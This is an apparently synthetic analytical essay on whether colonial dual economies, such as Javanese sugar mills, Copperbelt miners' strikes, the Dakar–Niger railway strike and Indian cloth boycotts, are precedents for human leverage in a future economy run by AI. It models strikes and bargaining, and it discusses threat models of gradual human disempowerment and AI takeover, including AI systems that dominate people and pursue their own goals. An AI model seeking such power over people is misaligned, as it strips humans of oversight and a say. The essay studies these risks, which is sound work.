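# Where colonial and developmental dual economies fail as precedents for AI-run economies

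## What the comparison with dual economies claims

A dual economy has two sectors that work by different rules. The modern sector consists of mines, plantations, factories, railways and offices run with outside capital and technology. The traditional sector consists of farming, herding and crafts. It includes most of the population but produces far less per head. The Dutch economist Julius Herman Boeke introduced the idea in the early twentieth century to describe the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

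The island of Java shows what Boeke had in mind. For much of the nineteenth century the colonial government made Javanese villagers deliver fixed amounts of sugar, coffee and other export crops as a kind of tax. The proceeds saved the Netherlands from bankruptcy, while Java went through famine and epidemics in the 1840s. After reforms in 1870, private firms took over much of the business. A sugar company would build a mill, rent irrigated rice land from the villages around it and hire villagers to plant and cut the cane. The company ran the mill according to world sugar prices, while the villagers beside it went on growing rice, largely for themselves.

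The mill could not make sugar without the village's land, water and labor, and this gave the Javanese villagers a little leverage. Leverage is whatever a group can withhold or inflict that makes the other side give way. The villagers had almost no voice, which is the ability to change decisions that affect the group, by vote, bargaining, law or protest.

Economists have two standard accounts of how a modern sector affects the people outside it. In the more hopeful one, the sector keeps growing and draws them in. The classic version is W. Arthur Lewis's *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), which divides a poor economy into a capitalist sector, which uses machinery and other reproducible capital, and a subsistence sector, which is everything else. Lewis argued that in Egypt, India or Jamaica the subsistence sector held so many people that employers could expand at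 the going wage without running short of unskilled workers. The spare workers were farmers on plots too small to occupy the whole family, dockers hoping for a day's work, market traders who each made a few sales, and domestic servants, who made up 16 per cent of the population in Barbados. Modern employment began as "tiny islands" among them and drew in more people as capital accumulated.

Lewis made two passing remarks that matter a good deal for AI. The first was that a shortage of skilled labour could delay expansion only for a while, because the capitalists or their government needed the skills and would soon pay to train more people. Lewis also considered Marx's claim that machinery would throw ever more people out of work, and rejected it because the accumulation of capital had so far shrunk the pool of spare labour. The hopeful picture depends on capital accumulation continuing to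 shrink that pool.

The other picture is the enclave, which is a mine, oilfield or plantation that exports nearly all its output and hires few local people. It can run for decades without drawing in the population around it. Oil production comes close to the pure type. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes oil states that invest just enough to extract the oil and get it to port. Java's sugar mills don't fit this picture because they needed villagers every season. An enclave needs a site, a road out and enough peace to operate, and the people who live there may be of some use to it or may only obstruct it.

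A similar split could open between an AI-run economy, in which AI systems carry out and direct production, investment and administration, and a human-run sector beside it, in which people still do and direct the work. A user of the web forum LessWrong describes nearly this split in the question *Can homo sapiens sustain an economy parallel to AI's?* The user supposes that the "progressive" part of the world has no use for "traditional people" but respects their property, and asks whether they could carry on trading among themselves. One reply suggests the Old Order Amish, a Christian farming community in North America that shuns most modern technology and limits its trade with outsiders. The Amish are a weaker precedent than they seem, because they rely on their neighbours to tolerate them and are citizens of a country where they can vote and go to court.

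The comparison is about recovery as well as survival. Colonised peoples and poor rural majorities lived for generations beside a modern sector they did not control, and many of them later won the vote or a state of their own. If people in a human-run sector could do the same, losing influence to an AI-run economy might mean a bad century. Otherwise, the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction, counting surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. They could be numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered in this sense.

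Colonial history can also support a pessimistic view. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that the closest precedent for the worst outcome is the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. He presents this outcome as a tail risk, unlikely but catastrophic. He also gives a milder example, the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan, who were superb swordsmen but no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Whether this history should reassure or alarm us depends on why some groups regained their say.

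### The argument that voice follows need

Drago and Laine offer two reasons why powerful actors, meaning states, corporations and large bureaucracies, look after ordinary people. People bring in money, usually through taxes or profits, and they can affect whether the powerful stay in power. A state that depends on taxes gains when its citizens grow more productive, so it tends to build schools and roads and keep its courts honest. Citizens with schooling and incomes can then press for more. The same thing happens inside companies. Silicon Valley firms, for example, offered free meals and laundry because programmers were scarce and could leave.

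On this argument, a government that no longer needs its people also stops caring for them. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the tendency of rentier states to neglect their people. Rentier states live on income such as oil revenue and hardly need to tax their citizens. Similarly, a government that draws its revenue from AI companies gets no return on a school. Drago and Laine point out that many parents may still want a human teacher, but that nobody with money has a reason to pay for one.

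Ben Garfinkel had reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from the history of democracy. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only about two hundred of them. Garfinkel borrowed an explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites resist democracy because they fear what commoners will vote for, and give in when that fear shrinks or their fear of revolt grows. In this account, industrialisation reduced the first fear because factories are harder to divide than estates, so voters had less reason to demand that the state seize them. It increased the fear of revolt because crowds gathered in cities and armies came to depend on masses of ordinary men.

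Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes and resistance to conscription would become pointless, and machines might put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose, because a large population living on welfare payments could vote for drastic redistribution. Garfinkel would bet against democracy if forced to, but did not claim much certainty. Theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm, and this one fails to explain many cases.

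Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the thesis its most general form in the January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that people could lose control of AI through ordinary competition, as AI becomes the better choice for work, decisions, art and even company. This would not require the sudden betrayal or the machine outwitting its makers that most stories about losing control involve. Institutions have served people partly because they could not run without them, and that dependence would fade everywhere at about the same time. Losses in one area would also make losses in another more likely, since people with no income have less influence over the state, and a culture that AI systems largely produce might come to approve of handing control to them.

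Garfinkel and *The Intelligence Curse* both rely on work by Acemoglu and Robinson, so their agreement shouldn't count as two separate findings. The historical record that all these arguments draw on also contains no economy that could do entirely without people.

Other writers dispute different parts of the thesis. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people will stop earning wages but points out that someone will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and if AI systems earn something, governments can tax it at more than half. The critique's author expects power to become concentrated among a few people, and thinks extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is about ten times more likely than every human losing power even though engineers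 have made AI do what its makers want.

Defenders of the thesis reply that a property right is worth only as much as the state that enforces it, and that control can exist in name only. British tax officials, for example, work in the name of a king who has no real say over the money. This reply has some merit, but it mostly concerns whether a small elite could keep its position. Both sides accept that everyone outside that elite could lose out, which is already most of the problem with a human-run sector.

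*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the worry by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This assumes that rulers would go on honouring the vote once they could ignore it without consequence, which is what Garfinkel doubted.

Pensioners are a better counter-example. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that mostly shares the pessimists' view, mentions that retired people have no jobs and yet hold more political power than any other group in the West. So people can keep political power after their work is no longer needed, at least for a while. Drago and Laine themselves allow in *The Intelligence Curse* that incentives do not settle what will happen, because cultures and institutions have great inertia. But most of today's pensioners had the vote while they were still working, and they live in states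 that depend on their children's work and taxes. Their case gives some hope to people who want to keep a say they already have, but much less to the people the colonial comparison is about, who have lost theirs and want it back.

### The no-need case

The no-need case is the limiting assumption that an AI-run economy gains nothing from human work, purchases, taxes, military service or consent. Like the frictionless surface in a physics problem, it doesn't have to hold exactly to be useful. It helps show which means of gaining a voice depended on people being needed.

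On work, at least, economic theory comes close to it. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, modelled an economy in which computers can do any job at some finite cost in computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing (energy and logistics, for instance), from accessory work, such as fine dining or the performing arts, which can stand still while everything else grows. In the long run computers can supply all the bottleneck work. Leaving aside a discount on accessory jobs, output then settles into a simple form:

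Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing capacity, H is the computing power needed to reproduce everything human workers do, and A is the output per unit of computing power.

The plus sign matters for workers' leverage. In many standard models labour and capital are multiplied together, so production stops if all the workers walk out. When they are merely added, a walkout removes H but production from Q continues. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computing capacity might one day reach 10^54. Eight billion people would then account for less than one part in 10^26 of the total. With today's capacity, which Restrepo puts at 10^21, human brains would still make up nearly all of the total, so the result describes a limit without saying when it would be reached.

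In Restrepo's model, however, each worker still earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them, and total wages are higher than before AI, provided the machines don't compete with people for a finite resource such as land. The no-need case treats the small remaining gain from human work as zero. It leaves open whether the AI-run economy has a use for anything else people have, just as an enclave that doesn't need villagers' labor may still have a use for their land.

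A further question is who commands the AI, and here the comparison has to keep three situations apart:

- AI still needs some human input, if only technicians, customers or soldiers.
- AI needs no human input, but some humans own or govern it.
- AI needs no human input, and no human rules it.

The research organisation RAND has modelled two simplified worlds that roughly match the first pair. In its "Tool World", AI only assists people. In its "Agent World", AI is fully autonomous and can replace every human worker, though RAND assumes it remains safe and does what its makers intend. The Agent World economy is three times larger by 2045, which suggests how strong the incentive to build an economy that doesn't need people could be.

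The no-need case covers both AI that has human owners and AI that has none, and these are very different opponents for a human-run sector. Human owners have relatives, reputations and perhaps a religion, and can feel shame or fear. Handing tasks to AI does not by itself end their involvement. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, people delegate decisions all the time and keep ways of changing the rules. The loss is serious when those ways disappear for good.

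The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines three terms for a world in which no human rules. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life, down to finding food and shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the course of civilisation, and for Bales even one human dictator who still decides things is enough to prevent it. These conditions can occur separately. A human-run sector could feed itself and raise its children in peace, yet have no influence over the economy next door. Bales also cautions that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would take extremely powerful AI, and he regards the case for expecting such AI as speculative.

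### Four routes and a bargaining example

Colonised and rural people gained a voice in many ways, most of which fall into four types. A group can withhold something the other side wants, as strikers, tax refusers and draft resisters do. It can do harm, by revolt or sabotage. It can persuade a ruler, a court or a foreign public. Or it can win control of the state that governs the modern sector.

Real campaigns mix withholding and harming, and the two are easy to confuse because a strike also hurts its target. A rough test is to ask what would happen if the group vanished overnight. If a mine's workers vanished, the mine would lose exactly what it loses during a strike, so the strikers' power comes from being needed. Saboteurs' power comes from the damage they do, since a pipeline would run better if they vanished.

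A small bargaining example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a modern side and a traditional side can produce 100 units between them if they agree. Each has an outside option, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. Assume they split the gain from agreeing equally, so each side receives its outside option plus half of whatever is left over. The traditional side's share is then:

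(100 + traditional outside option − modern outside option) ÷ 2

In a simple example, a modern sector that badly needs workers would make 40 alone, and the traditional sector would make 10. An agreement between them adds 50, which they split equally, so the traditional sector ends up with 35. In the no-need case, the modern sector has automated until it can make 90 alone. The two sectors then make 100 in total without an agreement, as much as they would with one, so the traditional sector gets only the 10 it makes alone. A fairer rule for sharing the gain would not help, because there is no gain to share. Threatening to walk away would not help either, because the modern sector would lose nothing.

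Suppose, however, that if talks fail the traditional side can cut the modern side from 90 to 70, though it would fall to 5 itself. Agreement is now worth 25 more to the two sides together than a fight, and splitting that gain equally raises the traditional side from 5 to 17.5.

| | Modern side alone | Traditional side alone | Gain from agreement | Modern side gets | Traditional side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
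| Modern sector needs workers | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| No need | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| No need, with a credible threat of harm | 70 | 5 | 25 | 82.5 | 17.5 |

The traditional side gains from the threat because carrying it out would make the modern side lose 20 and the traditional side only 5. The gain is half the difference, 7.5. If both sides would lose the same amount, the traditional side would gain nothing from the threat.

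The threat also has to be credible, and this is the weak point. A traditional side that carries out its threat drops from 10 to 5, so the modern side may suspect a bluff. A modern side that could guard its power lines or foresee every attack would have no reason to pay. The modern side might also make threats. If it could destroy the traditional side's livelihood without losing anything itself, and the traditional side could not retaliate, the outside options would be 90 for the modern side and 0 for the traditional side. The traditional side would then get 5, half of what it had when both sides left each other alone.

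So in the no-need case withholding becomes worthless, while the power to harm may keep some value, depending on who can hurt whom and how easily. The other routes change things that the example holds fixed. Persuasion changes what the modern side wants, so it might hand over more than it has to. A takeover changes who controls the modern side.

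## Workers and customers

Strikes and boycotts are the most direct ways to withhold labour and spending. Both helped colonised people win a say, but being needed as workers or customers was never enough on its own.

### How a labour surplus ends

In Lewis's 1954 model, the wage in the modern sector depends on what people could get by staying on the family farm. A family of ten might grow 100 sacks of rice on a plot so small that seven of them could grow just as much by working harder. Each person eats 10 sacks, so nobody will leave for a wage worth less than that. Employers usually had to pay 30 per cent or more above farm earnings, partly because living in town cost more and partly because people disliked the discipline of a mine or factory. A mill might therefore pay the equivalent of 13 sacks. As long as thousands of families are in the same position, it can hire as many people as it wants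 at that wage.

The workers produce more than the mill pays them, and the owners keep the difference. If the owners use it to build a second mill, they hire more people at the same wage, make a larger profit and can build a third. Lewis thought this was how a country went from saving 4 or 5 per cent of its national income to saving 12 to 15 per cent. In his account, saving rose because profits grew as a share of income and the people who received them did nearly all the saving, not because the population became thriftier. The only gain for workers was that more of them earned 13 sacks instead of 10.

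Wages start to rise when the surplus workers run out, which economists now call the Lewis turning point. In the example, once three of the family have left, the other seven share the 100 sacks and eat about 14 each, so a wage of 13 attracts nobody. Wages could also rise sooner if growing towns pushed up the price of food, farmers got better seeds or workers came to expect more. Lewis used a rough calculation to show why the surplus could run out even while the population grew. If it takes 3 per cent of national income to create jobs for 1 per cent more people, then investing 12 per cent creates enough jobs for population growth of 4 per cent a year, and growth above 2.5 per cent was rare at the time.

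Before the turning point, an employer can replace anyone who quits but cannot replace everyone at once, so workers have to act together to have any effect. Afterward, even a single resignation hurts the employer. Employers can still get around the shortage by bringing in workers from countries with surplus labor or by moving their capital there. Lewis noticed that trade unions were quick to restrict immigration but much slower to control the export of capital.

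Colonial employers had a reason to delay the turning point. Because the wage depended on what people could earn at home, plantation owners had "a direct interest in holding down the productivity of the subsistence workers". They gained nothing if peasants learned about new seeds, and they opposed schemes to settle peasants on land. Lewis wrote that every imperial power in modern Africa had impoverished the subsistence economy by taking land, demanding forced labour or imposing taxes that drove people into paid work. A United Nations profile of Lewis (2008) quotes a recollection of studying these practices in London in the 1930s and 1940s. One was a ban on Africans growing coffee in Kenya, which forced them to work for cash to pay their taxes.

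In the bargaining example's terms, employers worsened the traditional side's outside option so that they could hire people cheaply. That particular motive would be absent from an AI-run economy in the no-need case, because nobody there would want to hire them.

### Strikes on the Copperbelt

The Copperbelt is a group of mining towns in Zambia, formerly the British protectorate of Northern Rhodesia. Lewis had left parts of Africa out of the surplus model because men were acutely scarce there, and the Copperbelt of the 1920s fits that description. The historian Jane Parpart, in *Labor and Capital on the African Copperbelt* (1983), describes miners who responded to low pay or a bad manager by leaving for another mine. One man came to the Nchanga mine from Katanga, in the Belgian Congo, stayed eight years, then twice left for other mines and returned. The companies tried to prosecute deserters,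 with little success. Parpart argues that this freedom delayed collective action, because miners had little reason to organise a strike when they could do better by leaving.

The Depression turned the shortage into a surplus. The companies lowered wages after 1932 and did not restore them, and the Roan mine shed a third of its workers between April and June 1935. In early May the government announced a tax increase for townspeople, and on 21 May clerks at Mufulira spread the news and called for a strike. All work had stopped by the evening of the 22nd. A district officer arrested eight of the most outspoken strikers and promised an investigation, and production resumed the next day. Workers went on strike at the Nkana mine on 27 May and at Roan on 29 May. At Roan the police fired into a crowd, killing six men and wounding twenty-two. Strikers there told officials that if the government wanted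 more money it "must tell the mines to give us more money". They went back to work with the promise of an inquiry.

By 1937 the companies were short of labour again and competed for workers. They built houses for married miners and, with missionaries' help, opened schools, libraries and debating clubs. The Roan and Mufulira mines also took back returning workers at their old wage. By 1938 about a third of Roan's 6,884 African workers had been there for over two years. The companies still refused to consider any form of industrial representation, but the longer-serving men were learning how to run meetings and committees, and many already gave orders to gangs underground.

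They also had the example of the white miners, who had formed a union in 1937 and who struck at Mufulira and Nkana in March 1940 and won. African leaders had put up notices calling for their own strike if that happened. The companies tried to prevent it with a bonus of two shillings and sixpence. *Labor and Capital on the African Copperbelt* says this was per shift, but the colonial secretary told Parliament it was per monthly ticket, according to Hansard (1940), the official record of debates. The monthly figure must be right, since The Spectator (1941) put the average African wage at 22s. 6d. a month with food and housing. The average white miner earned £40 a month and a house, roughly 35 times as much in cash.

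Workers at Mufulira and Nkana refused the bonus, and by 30 March almost all of them had stopped work. At Mufulira they elected a committee of seventeen, nearly all of them underground supervisors, which decided to demand 10 shillings a day. Parpart interprets this as an opening bid. Between 5,000 and 6,000 strikers slept as a group on the football field, partly to stop anyone from going to work. They also offered to prove how much the mines depended on them by running a shift with no Europeans except the surveyors and electricians.

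On 3 April strikers at Nkana confronted a line of men whom they took for strike-breakers collecting their pay. Fighting broke out and troops fired on the crowd. By The Spectator's count, 17 Africans died and 70 were wounded. Hansard records that the mines were running normally by 8 April and that the colonial secretary promised a commission of inquiry. The workers did not win their wage demand, and Parpart counts the strike as a failure, but it began a longer struggle for representation. *Class Consciousness Among Zambian Copper Miners, 1950-1966* (Parpart 1982) describes how skilled African miners spent the 1940s fighting for representation, first for themselves and then for the whole workforce. An African Mineworkers' Union followed in 1949.

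Soldiers could end the strike, but the companies needed the same men back underground within days because soldiers could not mine the copper. The companies would still need those men in the next dispute. In the no-need case, where production does not depend on human labor, a defeated workforce would not get a second chance to gain concessions by striking.

### The railway strike in French West Africa

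The railway workers of French West Africa did better. Frederick Cooper's *'Our Strike'* (1996) describes how the union on the line from Dakar, in Senegal, to the Niger river came to lead the workers on all the railways that carried the region's trade. In 1946 the railways employed 478 Europeans and 1,729 Africans on their permanent staff, and another 15,726 as "auxiliaries". Many auxiliaries were skilled and stayed for years, but they got no housing allowance and could lose their jobs over minor offences.

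François Gning, the union's previous leader, had kept the railwaymen out of a general strike in Senegal in January 1946 that won other workers higher wages and union recognition. That May, a group of young clerks forced him out and put Ibrahima Sarr in charge. Sarr wanted a single scale of pay and benefits for Africans and Europeans that included the auxiliaries. Twenty rounds of talks produced no agreement. In April 1947 the union stopped the trains for three days while the French president and the colonial minister were visiting Senegal. Officials accepted the principle of a single scale because France had just extended citizenship to its African subjects and they did not want to be seen defending a racial pay scale.

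In August the railway's board rejected the deal. Management claimed that admitting about 2,000 auxiliaries to the permanent staff would more than triple the deficit and, without a subsidy, require a 130 per cent rise in rail charges. On 10 October 1947 about 17,000 railwaymen and 2,000 wharf workers went on strike. On 1 November only 38 Africans were at work. Workers in the Ivory Coast ended their strike in January, but most of the others held out until March 1948, when a new governor general brokered a compromise. The railway agreed not to punish people for striking, and auxiliaries began to move onto the permanent staff.

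Cooper attributes the strikers' endurance to their close ties with surrounding African communities. A man whose relatives farm can go without wages longer than a man who buys all his food, so the traditional sector strengthened the strikers' outside option, which colonial employers tried to weaken. Yet the equal pay the railwaymen demanded would have set them apart from the farmers and traders who were helping them.

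Although the strikers needed allies, the railway also needed the strikers. In 1938, soldiers had ended a strike at Thiès, the main junction, by shooting six strikers dead. By 1947 the French government wanted a stable, skilled African workforce and was basing its right to rule on a promise of equality, and both probably made it less willing to shoot strikers. But the promise alone had not been enough to get the auxiliaries onto the permanent staff, and it took five months without trains to make the government act on it.

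### Indian boycotts of British cloth

Customers can have leverage over producers who have no use for their labour. The cotton mills of Lancashire, in north-west England, did not employ Indian villagers, but before the First World War they sold India about two-fifths of the cloth they exported. Indian nationalists targeted this trade. In 1905 they launched a boycott to protest against the partition of Bengal, which Britain reversed in 1911. During the non-cooperation campaign that Mohandas Gandhi led from 1920 to 1922, supporters burned foreign cloth in public and picketed the shops that sold it. India's imports of foreign cloth fell from 1,020 million rupees to 570 million within a year. In 1930 another campaign began, and India's imports of British cloth fell from about £26 million to under £14 million.

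The boycott was only partly responsible for the second fall. The Depression was shrinking trade everywhere, India had raised its tariffs, and Japanese and Indian mills were taking customers from Lancashire. But the British government was willing to bargain over the boycott. In March 1931, sixteen years before independence, Gandhi made a pact with the viceroy, Lord Irwin. The Congress party agreed to stop using the boycott of British goods as a political weapon, and the government released political prisoners and allowed peaceful picketing.

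The boycotters could use Indian cloth instead, from local mills or from the spinning wheel that Gandhi promoted. The Lancashire mills had built their capacity for export and could not quickly find other buyers for so much cotton. Ordinary people would have similar leverage as customers of an AI-run economy only if the machines were making things that no one else would buy.

### Why need so often brought force

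Caribbean sugar planters needed workers at least as badly as the Copperbelt companies did, and they met that need with slavery. This is the best objection to the idea that workers gain a voice when employers need them. An employer who needs workers can offer better terms, but can also make it dangerous to refuse.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky analysed this choice in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model an employer chooses how much to spend on coercion, as well as how much to pay. Coercion lowers what the worker gets by refusing. The worker accepts if

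pay − cost of effort ≥ outside option − punishment

Suppose a farmer could make 10 at home and would want another 4 to make up for the effort of working in a mine. A mine that uses no force has to offer 14. If refusing would bring a punishment as bad as losing 6, the mine only has to offer 8. It saves 6 per worker, so it gains from coercion as long as guards and prisons cost less than that.

In the full model, coercion and effort reinforce each other. Force makes hard work cheaper to obtain, and employers gain more from force when hard work is more valuable. A higher price for copper or sugar can therefore make employers more brutal. Better opportunities for workers elsewhere have the opposite effect. Scholars have blamed a labour shortage for serfdom in eastern Europe, but credited a shortage after the Black Death with ending it in the west. The model helps explain how both could be true.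 Scarcity raises the value of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, and it also raises what they could earn elsewhere, which discourages it. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and laws that stop people from leaving can weaken the second.

Miners on the early Copperbelt could walk to another employer, and prosecution did not stop them from leaving. In Kenya, the government removed an alternative to wage work by banning Africans from growing coffee. The Gulf states' economies now depend heavily on migrant workers, but many of these workers need an employer to keep their right to stay, and they have almost no political say. Scarcity gives workers bargaining power only if they can legally quit. Quitting can get individuals better jobs, but workers must also organise to win a say as a group. The white miners of the Copperbelt had scarce skills, freedom to quit and a recognised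 union, and the companies settled with them. A week later, troops fired on African miners.

If the need for labour can lead to slavery, an AI-run economy that does not need human labour has no reason to enslave anyone for it. People in a human-run sector would be free of one of the worst features of colonial rule, though other motives for force, such as wanting their land, would remain.

### What a strike would cost an automated economy

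Restrepo's formal definition of bottleneck work explains why computers end up doing all of it. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Suppose people kept one bottleneck job to themselves, such as maintaining power lines. Computing power would keep growing while the number of line workers stayed the same, until line maintenance limited output. An extra line worker would then be so valuable that it would be worth using almost any amount of computing to replace one.

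From then on, a worker cannot earn more than the value of the computing that would replace them. In the October 2025 version of the chapter, Restrepo calls accessory work "supplementary" and shows that people whose supplementary jobs are not automated earn less than this limit. If their pay rose to the limit, it would become worthwhile to automate their jobs too. Wages therefore stop growing while the economy continues to grow, and labour's share of total income tends to zero.

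A small example shows how full automation changes workers' power to strike. Suppose replacing each of 100 workers would take 2 units of computing, so their labour is worth 200 units of computing. Before full automation, assume output is the square root of the product of computing and labour, a standard textbook form in which half the income goes to workers and half to the owners of the machines. After full automation, each unit of computing produces one unit of output, and total output is the sum of computing and labour, with labour measured in units of computing.

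| | Output | Output during a strike | Wages the owners save | Owners' net loss | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, computing 800 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Added, computing 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| Added, computing 8,000 | 8,200 | 8,000 | 200 | 0 | 2.4% |
| Added, computing 800,000 | 800,200 | 800,000 | 200 | 0 | 0.025% |

Each worker earns 2 in every row. In the first row, a strike stops production and the owners lose their entire income. In the others, the owners lose 200 of output and save 200 in wages, so they are as well off as before, even in the second row, where workers still produce a fifth of output. A strike stops hurting the owners as soon as the economy becomes additive, long before labour's share gets close to zero.

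The example oversimplifies by assuming that the owners can move computing and robots to the strikers' jobs without delay, which is easier with software than with a crane. A sudden walkout might still disrupt production for a few days or weeks, but it would not end it. Owners who expected strikes could also keep some machines in reserve.

Strikes in supplementary jobs would not change the result much. In Restrepo's equation, the value of this work is added to what computing produces, and all of that added value is paid out as wages to the people who do the work. If musicians and waiters stopped work, audiences and diners would lose out, and cooks might too, but power stations and data centres would run as before.

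### The comparative advantage reply

Many economists would answer that people can always find work, however good the machines are. The argument goes back to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that a country that is better than another at producing everything can still gain by concentrating on what it does best and importing the rest. Computing power is finite, so it can make sense to use it for some jobs and leave others to people.

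Restrepo agrees that wages would stay above zero but does not accept that people would keep the important jobs. In Ricardo's model, when one country is very large, it makes both goods itself and its costs determine their relative price. The idea that both countries must specialise completely is a common misreading. The AI side would be the large country, so it would do bottleneck work alongside people and pay them what the computing for the same work would have cost.

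So comparative advantage is an argument about wages, not leverage. In the last row of the table, people have a real job at a real wage, and trading with them adds 200 to what the machines can produce. The workers receive all of it. If the trade stopped, they would lose their wages and the owners would lose nothing. In a less perfect market, the owners might keep part of the gain, but they would still lose at most 200 out of 800,200.

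Even the wage is less secure than it looks, because Restrepo's result that total wages rise assumes that some workers could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce as they used to. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people do.) Since a competitive economy already uses its workers where they add most, their pay outside the zone must be at least what they could make inside it. The zone is close to what a human-run sector would be. Restrepo's proviso about finite resources matters here because the zone would need fields and energy. If data centre operators could outbid it for both, the freedom to return to the old way of working would be worth little. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and notes that people who own such resources would gain from the higher prices, but many people own neither.

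### Whether the machines would need buyers

A common reassurance is that companies cannot automate away everyone's wages, because nobody would be left to buy their products. Lewis recounts much the same argument between the economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo two centuries ago. Malthus asked what capitalists would do with an ever-growing surplus of goods. Ricardo replied that they would either consume it or use it to create more capital, and that there would be no glut as long as they did not hoard. Malthus then asked why anyone would keep making capital only to make more of it, and Marx answered that capitalists have a passion for accumulating it.

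Ricardo's reply works better for an AI-run economy than it did for his own. In his version, the owners used the surplus to pay more workers, who then bought food and clothes. An AI-run economy would not need a mass market to use its surplus. It could build power stations and chip factories, which would then supply the computing to build more of them. Human owners of the machines could also buy mansions, medical research or rockets. If no human was in charge, the spending would follow whatever goals the AI systems had.

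The mix of products would change, though. A factory that makes cheap shoes needs ordinary customers, and its owners would suffer if those customers disappeared. They could sell the factory and invest in something richer buyers wanted, which the Lancashire mill owners could not easily do. Restrepo lists feeding and sheltering people among the likely bottlenecks, which makes sense in an economy that exists to serve people. Whether they would still be bottlenecks in an economy that served only a few owners, or none, depends on what those in control wanted, which the mathematics does not determine.

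Boycotts would weaken along with strikes, because most people's spending comes from their wages. In the last row of the table, all workers together could withhold only 200 of spending from an economy of 800,200. They could withhold more if they owned shares or received a generous public income. But a public income paid out of taxes on AI would be an unreliable basis for a boycott, since whoever controlled the payments could stop them. Savings or property in people's own names would give them more independence, at least while the courts protected their ownership.

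### While firms still need people

The economy of 2026 is far from the no-need case. Firms still rely on people for a great deal of work, partly because current AI systems beat humans in some kinds of knowledge and lag behind in others. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) starts from this unevenness. In one arrangement it models, machines attempt problems and ask a person for help when they get stuck. Suppose answering a request takes the person a tenth of the time a machine spends on a problem, and the machines get stuck on one problem in five. One person can then support 50 machines. If the machines improve and get stuck on only one problem in fifty, the same person can support 500.

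A walkout would reduce the first firm's output by up to a fifth and the second's by at most a fiftieth. Workers would lose leverage as the machines improved, unless the remaining problems could stop all other work, as a broken signal stops a railway.

Workers would not necessarily see this coming from their pay. Ide and Talamàs find that progress in what AI already does well always raises human income, because machines stop passing on problems that people could not have solved anyway. Progress in what AI does badly lowers human income if people and machines can combine partial solutions, but can raise it if each can only give the other a complete solution. People could therefore earn more each year while employers came closer to not needing them.

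Some workers would probably gain bargaining power shortly before losing it. Restrepo considers a transition in which computing is plentiful and each job is automated as soon as somebody works out how. Workers whose jobs cannot yet be automated earn large temporary wage premiums, but their pay drops suddenly when the last of their tasks is automated. If computing is scarce, the change is gradual and people have time to move between tasks.

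The last people an AI-run economy needed could use their position in very different ways. The white miners of the Copperbelt used theirs to keep Africans out of skilled jobs, although some of their leaders hoped for a multiracial union and thought it would have won every strike. On the railways of French West Africa, about a tenth of the African workers were permanent staff. Under Gning's leadership they had mostly looked after themselves, but under Sarr they also went on strike for the auxiliaries, who were not permanent staff.

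## Soldiers, taxpayers and local officials

Colonial governments needed people to mine copper and buy cloth, but also to serve in the army, pay taxes and keep order in villages that a European official might visit once a year. These needs sometimes led them to make political concessions, though often to people other than those who had served or paid.

### Ruling through the ruled

Britain governed India with a tiny staff. Copland's *India 1885-1947* (2001) counts just over 6,000 Europeans in the public service in 1887. About 1,000 of them belonged to the Indian Civil Service, which held the senior posts. In 1921 India had roughly one European, official or not, for every 1,500 Indians. Of the 168,000 Britons there in 1931, 60,000 were in the army and police and only 4,000 in civil government, according to Open Magazine's *The Un-Indian Civil Service*. The African colonies were similar. Richens's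 *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (2009) finds barely 3,000 European administrators in British, French and Belgian Africa in the late 1930s, about one for every 30,000 Africans.

Colonial states worked through chiefs, clerks, police and traders from the colonised population because it saved money. Governments in London and Paris expected colonies to pay their own way, and most of the people they could tax were poor farmers. A European official cost far more than a local clerk and usually knew less about the district. In much of British Africa, district officers had instructions to find out whom people already obeyed and put that person in charge of the courts and the tax. Where no such person existed, as in much of south-eastern Nigeria, officials still appointed chiefs, whom people despised.

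Intermediaries expected something in return. In India, about 600 princes ruled a third of the subcontinent, which saved Britain the expense of governing it, and Britain left them more or less alone. The landlords of Oudh, in the north, gained by rebelling. Many joined the great revolt of 1857 and brought their tenants with them. The government had been planning to give their land to the peasants, but it dropped the plan, confirmed the landlords in their estates and made some of them magistrates. The tenants lost their chance of receiving the land.

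The British historian Ronald Robinson based a general theory on such bargains in a 1972 essay. An empire that used force for everything would cost more than it earned, so its officials had to find local people who gained from working with them. These people had some influence over what the empire could do, because they would lose their followers if the empire demanded too much. Colonial rule lasted as long as enough of them thought the bargain worth keeping, and ended when nationalists won them over or made it too risky for them to cooperate, and the rulers ran out of replacements. Robinson thought this explained how so few Europeans could take over whole societies, and how fairly small nationalist movements could persuade them to leave.

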